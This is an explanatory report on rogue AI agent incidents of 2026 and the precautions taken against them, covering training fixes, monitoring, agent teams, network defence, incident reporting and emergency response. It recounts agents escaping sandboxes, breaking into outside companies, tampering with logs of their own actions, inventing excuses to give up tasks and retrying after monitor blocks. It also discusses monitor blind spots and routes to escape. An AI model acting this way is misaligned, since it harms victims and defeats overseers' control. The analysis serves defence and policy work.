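Anthropic had originally worried that these tasks made the model lazy. It no longer thinks they were a major cause, but the worry is reasonable in principle. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent gives a task a 10% chance of being impossible, and thinks it has a 5% chance of solving the task if it is possible. Giving up earns the full reward if the task is impossible and nothing otherwise, so it is worth 0.10 on average. Trying honestly is worth

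0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045

The agent does better by giving up, even though the task is probably possible. Invented excuses for giving up already accounted for 18.6% of the biased reasoning that Anthropic flagged in Mythos 5's training, so developers also need to reward persistence on hard but solvable tasks.

Developers also need to stop rewarding forbidden shortcuts in training. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training because the model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that never mentioned one. In April, the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as exploitable scoring or broken tasks. It had been producing environments faster than it could check them. Even afterwards, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty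 environments in use.

To find out what happens without such checks, Anthropic took 80 real environments that it knew were exploitable and trained a model on them. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, this model attacked in 38% of runs, while eight normally trained models never did. This is strong evidence that faulty training can cause the behaviour, but weaker evidence that clean training prevents it, because one of the eight, Mythos 5, broke into a real company in a separate incident.

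Newer models do better on some tests. In simulated coding jobs that an agent could not finish without probing or breaking its sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic suspects the improvement comes from removing exploitable environments, but has not confirmed this.

Fixing a flawed training environment doesn't fix the models already trained in it. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports experiments in which models learned to exploit flaws in their training. The exploits carried over to other settings in limited ways and could pass to models trained on the first model's output. In several cases they lasted longer in models that learned them by reinforcement learning than in models that learned them by imitation. A developer who finds a faulty environment should therefore test every model trained in it, as well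 as models trained on those models' output. OpenAI went further with the research model behind the attack. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives.

When developers can't find every flaw, they may be able to limit what the model learns from the ones they miss. A team that included researchers from Anthropic tested inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions openly ask for the unwanted behaviour, such as faking a solution to pass a test. The model is meant to learn to do this when asked, and so be less likely to do it otherwise. The method reduced the unwanted behaviour in four settings with little loss of useful ability. In all four, models learned by imitating examples, so the results don't show how well the method works in reinforcement learning, where most of the problems described here arose.

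### Monitoring and response

An alert is useful only if it reaches someone authorized and willing to stop the run. Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff had advised that stopping was unnecessary.

OpenAI's monitors should now notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If the alert is serious, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 19 July, the agents read OpenAI's stored secrets 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert, whereas under the new rule staff would have paused the test within an hour.

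OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but such a monitor is easier to build when its developers already know what it has to find.

The rule will be hard to follow if there are many false alarms. For example, if a company makes 100,000 runs a day and its monitor wrongly raises a serious alert on one in a thousand, staff get 100 false alarms a day. If each takes up to 30 minutes to check, they could take up to 50 hours of staff time a day. Tired staff may start dismissing alerts, and a company under commercial pressure may raise the threshold for an alert.

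Anthropic tested several monitors on records of its incidents, including the filter from its coding product's automatic mode, which blocks a dangerous action but lets the agent continue. This filter would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and 7% of the research model's. In a few replays, Mythos 5 often responded to a block by trying something similar, while Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking. For its own tests, Anthropic now uses a stricter monitor that blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company says this monitor reliably catches the behaviour in its incidents, although it built the monitor after discovering the first three.

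Developers would also be wise to use both a monitor that sees a model's reasoning and one that doesn't. The monitor that missed the Mythos 5 incident flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when it could see the reasoning, compared with about 50% when it couldn't. But the same monitor caught the research model largely because that model had described the harm it was doing.

Agents may also interfere with monitoring, as in the two cases that OpenAI disclosed in October. Monitors and records should therefore be where agents can't change them. During the ExploitGym runs, some agents tried to tamper with the records of their own actions, but OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors used. Anthropic also needed complete records for the replays that allowed it to correct its first explanation.

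Companies have been slower to tell outsiders. OpenAI reported the first flaw in its software store to the store's maker within a day of investigating the failure, but Australia's government waited months to hear about the Medicare breach. OpenAI's plan says someone should be clearly responsible for coordinating notices to affected parties, but sets no deadline like the 30-minute one for its own staff. An early warning might let a victim change stolen passwords before anyone uses them, even if the company doesn't yet know exactly what happened.

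### Teams of agents

Developers increasingly have several agents work together, and tests of a single agent may not predict how a team will behave. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams in *Aligning AI Teams*, using five Claude models and about 30 runs for most combinations of model and team design.

In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had two goals, to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so even a perfect program would have to treat 27 patients to meet the first goal:

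(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost. Each team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. Teams built on Mythos Preview caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than the same model did working alone. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for the two less capable models.

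Srinivasan and colleagues then changed how the teams worked. The table gives their estimates across all five models. The last column shows the share of each gain that they could attribute to agents testing the whole program, finding harm and trying to fix it.

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, compared with the basic team | Share explained by testing, discovering and fixing |
|---|---|---|
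| One agent alone | 24.1 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 points, not statistically significant | 74% |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 points | 6% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 points | 76% |
| Team with both a specification and a lead | 31.8 points | 62% |

The main problem seems to have been diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams kept to their own parts of the program and tested the whole less often. They were also more likely to ignore any harm they noticed or pass the problem to another agent. A safety lead was one programmer who was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change any file. The written specification worked differently, apparently by making every agent more cautious. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers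 were told to look for safety problems.

The second task was to build a news recommender that would attract readers without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, about 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A developer therefore can't assume that a model whose teams behave well on one task will do so on another. Combining a lead with a specification was again the most reliable arrangement, though it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6. Diffusion of responsibility explained less of the difference than in the sepsis task. In a third set of tests, where agents wrote consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead brought Opus 4.1's teams above the level of a single agent.

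The study supports appointing a safety lead in a team that people set up deliberately, at least for Claude models. It provides less guidance on rogue AI systems, because the agents in the study neglected a goal they had been given but didn't break into anything. At OpenAI, the agents formed a group without permission, so nobody could appoint a lead. The safety lead's wide permissions also conflict with the advice to give each agent as little access as possible, and a lead that can repair any file can also damage it. A cautious developer could let the lead halt work and request changes without letting it make them, but Srinivasan and colleagues did not test whether a lead with these limited powers would still help.

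## Precautions for networks, model release and public oversight

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which had no control over how OpenAI isolated or monitored them. Network owners, governments and the people who decide who gets access to a model can take their own precautions. Most of these measures predate AI agents, and each has a drawback or faces a serious objection.

### Faster patching

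Patches for the flaws behind Slammer, WannaCry and NotPetya existed before those worms did, so the obvious advice is to install patches sooner. AI makes this more urgent. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Claude Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a publicly disclosed flaw in the core of Windows. A company that installs patches once a month would leave such a flaw open for weeks.

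The objection to patching is that it can break things. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes a run of failures between 11 and 17 November at organisations including Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA). A fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack.

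Experts quoted in *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (The Straits Times, 2026) blamed hurried patching for the outages. One of them, Yuval Itzchakov of the security company A Security, said emergency patches go into core systems within hours, often without full testing. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier.

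Hurried patching probably caused the NSA's outage, but its part in the others is unclear. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that some of the NSA's systems had failed to restart after patches for PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, which doesn't sound like an emergency patch. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update.

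Even if each patch is fairly safe, installing many of them can make a serious outage likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each patch has a 0.1% chance of causing one. An organisation that installs 60 patches in a month has a 6% chance of at least one serious outage, while one that installs 1,200 has a 70% chance. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has warned that mass outages could become normal (Hale, 2026, *You do increase the risk of something going wrong*).

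Operators can reduce this risk by choosing which patches to rush. Attackers were known to have used 1,363 of the 100,000 flaws publicly disclosed in 2026, or about one in 73, according to Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck, also quoted in The Straits Times. It makes sense to patch those first and test the other patches properly. But nobody knows in advance which flaws attackers will use, and the share they use may rise now that exploits take so little work to write.

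### Networks that limit damage

Patching can't close a flaw that nobody has found yet, so owners also need to limit how far an intruder can get.

| Measure | A case where it mattered | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Separated systems | NotPetya spread from one computer in Maersk's Ukrainian office to its systems worldwide | People need connections between the parts, and each connection is a possible route |
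| Limited credentials | OpenAI's agents used logins that Hugging Face users had exposed | Logins that expire sooner or open fewer systems interrupt legitimate work |
| Backups | One offline server in Ghana survived NotPetya | They do nothing about stolen data, and an intruder can wipe any that it can reach |
| Manual fallbacks | English hospitals lost email during WannaCry | Staff need regular practice, and working by hand is slower |
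| Services that keep working when partly compromised | Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, although agents controlled other machines | They need spare equipment and careful design |

Separation can help a lot if it holds. Suppose a company divides 1,000 computers into ten groups of 100, and an intruder in one group has a 10% chance of getting into each of the others. The intruder then reaches 190 computers on average:

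100 + 9 × 0.1 × 100 = 190

Without the divisions, it could reach all 1,000. A single service shared by every group could also let it reach all 1,000, much as the software store connected OpenAI's sandboxes. The laboratory network where Guan and colleagues tested a worm had no such divisions.

These measures are not new. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) says that operators often neglect them because of cost, complexity or misplaced confidence in their existing defences. Cost is a real objection for a small hospital or water company, which pays every year for protection it may never need. But the same measures help with ordinary worms, failed patches and power cuts, so the case for them doesn't depend on any estimate of the risk from rogue AI systems.

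### AI on the defenders' side

Hugging Face used AI to detect the July break-in and to separate real damage from decoy activity, but too late to prevent the theft. The agents first ran commands there on a Saturday afternoon, and the company did not lock them out until Monday. It has since changed its alerts so that serious ones page someone within minutes on any day of the week.

It advises other defenders to prepare before an incident by choosing and testing a capable model that runs on their own computers. A commercial model's safeguards may block the analysis, as they did in July, and using an outside service also means sending it stolen credentials and attack data. Many smaller organisations couldn't afford the hardware, so they would need a shared service or special access to a commercial model.

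The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) argues that the US needs AI-based defences because export controls and ethical pledges can't keep up with a technology that is cheap to copy. Experts disagree about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that AI is slightly better at exploiting flaws than at fixing them. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser now at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, thinks it is more useful to defenders. Both could be right about different organisations, since a large company with plenty of engineers can fix the flaws AI finds, but a small one may not be able to.

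Defensive AI that can disconnect machines by itself could shut down a healthy service after a false alarm. Limiting it to raising alerts would avoid this, but people may then respond too slowly.

### Restricting the strongest models

Developers can also restrict their most capable hacking models to approved users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos through verification programmes. However, *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that government directives had led to the withdrawal of earlier versions.

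The purpose is to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers have the same tool. When Anthropic introduced this two-version arrangement in June, it first gave Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Most forecasters in GovAI's survey expected this kind of early access to reduce the risk from worms, though they disagreed about how much.

The safeguards also catch some harmless requests, though Anthropic expects this to happen less often as it improves them. Approved users can also lose control of their access. If 150 organisations each had a 0.5% chance a year of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one failure in a given year would be 53%. Once Anthropic noticed a failure, it could cut off that organisation, because the model stays on computers that Anthropic controls.

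Restricted release protects much less against rogue AI systems than against misuse. The Claude break-ins and the AI Security Institute's incident happened in tests run by or for organisations that any sensible vetting programme would approve, and the testers had good reason to switch the filters off. Approval to use a model does not show how well the user will contain it, so developers should check that as well.

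The most common objection is that open-weight models will undo the restriction. In the Los Alamos National Laboratory paper *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) point out that open models are not far behind commercial ones and that the US cannot control what other countries release. They also call safeguards "notoriously brittle". Once someone publishes an open-weight model as good at hacking as Mythos, anyone could download it and remove its safeguards, and no company could switch it off.

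The restriction would still have given defenders some time. If the open-weight model arrives six months later, they could repair much of what they find in the first three months, at least on machines whose owners install patches, but the restriction will have achieved very little if the model arrives after one month. If open-weight models were banned, defenders would also lose a useful tool, as Hugging Face relied on one to analyse the attack.

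### Military cyber agents

Governments may be the least willing to restrict these abilities, because they want to use them. Dubber and Lazar are concerned with military AI cyber agents, which plan and carry out cyber operations without human direction. Using one would be deliberate, but the danger they describe is that its makers lose control of it. Their argument goes like this:

1. States want to be able to threaten power, water and fuel supplies, and some may want a system that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys their government.
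2. Competition pushes them to deploy such agents before testing them fully.
3. A rogue drone eventually runs out of fuel or ammunition, but software can copy itself.
4. Copies spread across many networks could repair each other's losses, so defenders could never be sure they had removed them all.

The first two premises are plausible. NotPetya, an earlier cyberweapon, spread far beyond its intended target. But Dubber and Lazar found no public evidence that any state had deployed a fully autonomous agent, and in 2025 they considered a reliable planning component possible but unproven. Agents have since become much better at long tasks, and the laboratory worms of 2026 combined several of the steps that Dubber and Lazar thought still needed joining.

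The third premise leaves out the hardware a large model needs. Dubber and Lazar suggest that an agent could split its model among many machines. They admit this would be slow but treat the slowness as an engineering problem.

A language model split across several machines could be very slow, because it writes one piece of a word at a time and each piece would have to pass through every part of the model. If ten machines hold the parts and each transfer takes a twentieth of a second, one piece takes half a second, and a plan 2,000 pieces long takes about 17 minutes. An agent could still do harm at that speed, but defenders would have more time to respond.

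Dubber and Lazar list breaches in which thieves moved hundreds of gigabytes unnoticed, in reply to the objection that copying large models would be conspicuous. Their reply is good on data transfer but less convincing on hardware, since a model would occupy expensive processors for as long as it ran.

Three kinds of precaution have been proposed. To limit the spread of AI cyber tools, states should avoid operations that could leak them and should not give them to proxy groups, and researchers should weigh the risks before publishing relevant models. Defenders should develop AI that recognises unusual behaviour and can disable a hostile agent. Operators of essential services should separate their networks, keep manual controls, and store critical records in non-digital form.

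Dubber and Lazar reject an international ban as the main solution because cyber weapons are cheap, deniable and hard to verify. A state can't prove what exploits it holds without revealing them, which would make them useless. But the limits on proliferation that Dubber and Lazar propose depend on restraint by the same secretive states, and that restraint would also be hard to verify. Their proposals for essential services are the strongest, because they would work without any agreement and would help even if no military agent ever escaped. Paper records, for example, could help people restart a modern power grid.

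### Reporting serious incidents

Governments need to know about an incident before they can respond to it. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act all require developers of the most capable models to report some incidents.

| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Deaths or injuries from stolen models or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
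| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Much the same kinds of incident | 72 hours after determining that one has occurred |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law | "Without undue delay" |

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice with specific deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

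The break-in at Hugging Face fits these categories poorly. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The agents injured nobody, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The category for deception might apply, since some agents tampered with records of their own actions. But it covers only deception that subverts the developer's controls or monitoring, happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI could have argued that the incident did not qualify. Under the EU's law, whether it qualified would depend on how officials classified the stolen data.

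Lower thresholds would capture more near misses, which are the most useful incidents for forecasters. They would also produce many reports of trivial misbehaviour, and a small government office might overlook the serious ones. One solution would be to require a quick report whenever an agent gets into an outside organisation's system without permission, whatever the damage. Unauthorised access is easier to establish than whether a model was deceptive, and this rule would have covered most of the serious cases of 2026.

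Another weakness is that these deadlines start only when the developer learns of the incident. Anthropic did not discover the January break-in by Claude Opus 4.6 until August, so even a 24-hour deadline would not have shortened that seven-month delay. Requiring developers to search their test records regularly would help more. SB 53 does require large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the quality of those assessments is limited by how well the company searches for problems.

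The laws also direct these reports to officials rather than victims. Data-protection rules sometimes require separate notice to the people affected, but an organisation needs to know quickly if an agent has entered its server, even if no personal data was involved.

### Independent investigation

A report to the authorities may describe an incident without explaining its cause. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR called on AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and investigate the worst in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Independent researchers should lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly.

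METR wants investigators to establish what the agents did, which safeguards were active, and whether the agents deceived people or would have gone further in other circumstances. Investigators should then look for the cause in training and judge whether the developer's planned fix addresses it. They would need permission to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they would also retrain a model without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappears.

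The investigation at OpenAI fell well short of this because the researchers could not run the main model or examine its training. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing narrower findings sooner. Early findings also have risks, as Anthropic's first explanation of its break-ins showed, so investigators should separate what they have established from what they suspect.

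Two agreements have since given outsiders longer access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced places for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

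These arrangements should solve the problem of having only six days to understand an incident. Assessors who are already inside also know which records exist and whom to ask. But the companies still choose the assessors and could end the agreements, and assessors who spend months in an office may come to share the assumptions of the people who work there. Even legitimate redactions can matter a lot. For example, METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating appeared without most of its strongest evidence.

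A public investigator with legal powers to demand records, as air accident investigators have, could investigate without being invited. It would have trouble hiring, since AI companies employ many of the people who understand these systems and can pay them more. It could borrow specialists for particular cases, provided they disclosed their ties to the companies.

### Slowing development

Some proposals would slow AI development to give these precautions time to catch up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a general pause but outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Developers of the most capable models would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators, and the government could block dangerous training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

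This waiting period targets self-improvement directly, but its effect would be modest. If a company would otherwise take six months to build each such model, the wait would extend that to eight or nine months, cutting the pace by a quarter to a third. Anthropic took at least as long as this wait to notice some of its models' break-ins, so the wait would help only if people used it to look for problems.

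David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The suspicion is reasonable, because a company with hundreds of safety staff can absorb the cost of assessments and testing far more easily than a new competitor. Lawmakers could reduce this advantage by exempting small developers and keeping the leading companies from writing the tests. But a rule that suits Anthropic could still reduce risk, so the charge doesn't by itself show that the plan would fail, though it is a reason to examine each measure closely.

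On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time.

Such limits require a measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

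perplexity = 1 ÷ (geometric mean of the probabilities given to each piece of text that came next)

If a model gives the correct next piece a probability of 1/4 in half of cases and 1/16 in the other half, the geometric mean is 1/8, so the perplexity is 8. A better predictor has a lower perplexity. It takes little compute to calculate and applies to any language model.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, became much better at programming while its language model, and therefore its perplexity, stayed the same. Kaplan also warned that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. That could make matters worse, since much of the evidence for reward hacking comes from reinforcement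 learning. A combination of tests would be harder to game, though companies would then have to agree on how to weigh them.

National laws and voluntary agreements leave out developers in other countries. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty that would halt dangerous advances but preserve access to current, safe applications. This would address foreign competition better than a 90-day wait in one country, but it would be much harder to negotiate. Governments would also have to agree on which advances are dangerous, which is the same measurement problem on a larger scale.

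### Responding to an AI system that is already spreading

If prevention fails, governments would need to know what they are dealing with. The research organisation RAND explored this in four two-hour exercises, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). Participants played senior US officials during a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading around the world.

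Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI system. They also thought existing capabilities would be inadequate, and asked for rapid analysis of AI models, secure communications, backup systems for essential services, and a plan made beforehand. The exercises show what informed people would want in such a crisis, but not how likely it is, because the scenario assumed the agents had already spread.

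The concern about attribution has since proved realistic, because Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it until OpenAI came forward. In a larger emergency, a government would need to be able to ask all major developers to search their logs at once, and the developers would need to be willing to admit what they found.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a second RAND study, found no shared definition of loss of control and no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. It recommends agreeing on definitions, having developers regularly practise escalation procedures, giving employees protected channels to raise concerns, and considering mandatory reporting. It also warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of substantial resources before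 anyone detects it.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), also from RAND, considers the most extreme case, in which an AI system has spread worldwide, or soon will, and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat. It examines three responses that the US might attempt quickly and alone.

One option was to damage electronics by detonating nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Strongly affecting even a tenth of the world's land might take about 150 detonations, and many machines would probably survive inside buildings. Other countries could also mistake the detonations for a nuclear attack. Another option was to shut down the internet, but this would disrupt essential services and probably would not work fully because the network has so many alternative routes. The last option was to release specialised AI to hunt the rogue system. This would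 be more precise, but it is speculative, and people might lose control of that AI too.

Vermeer concludes that none of these is likely to be reliable, and that planning and prevention therefore matter most. This conclusion applies to the worst case. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as separating networks or cutting power to data centres, which would be far more useful against a smaller outbreak. OpenAI's agents, for example, could not continue once staff ended their runs.

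The most useful preparations for an outbreak on that scale are fairly ordinary. Cloud providers and developers could agree in advance on who may suspend an account or shut down a group of machines, and rehearse doing it on a weekend. They would also need a way to reach each other outside the affected network, which the people fighting the Morris worm in 1988 often lacked.
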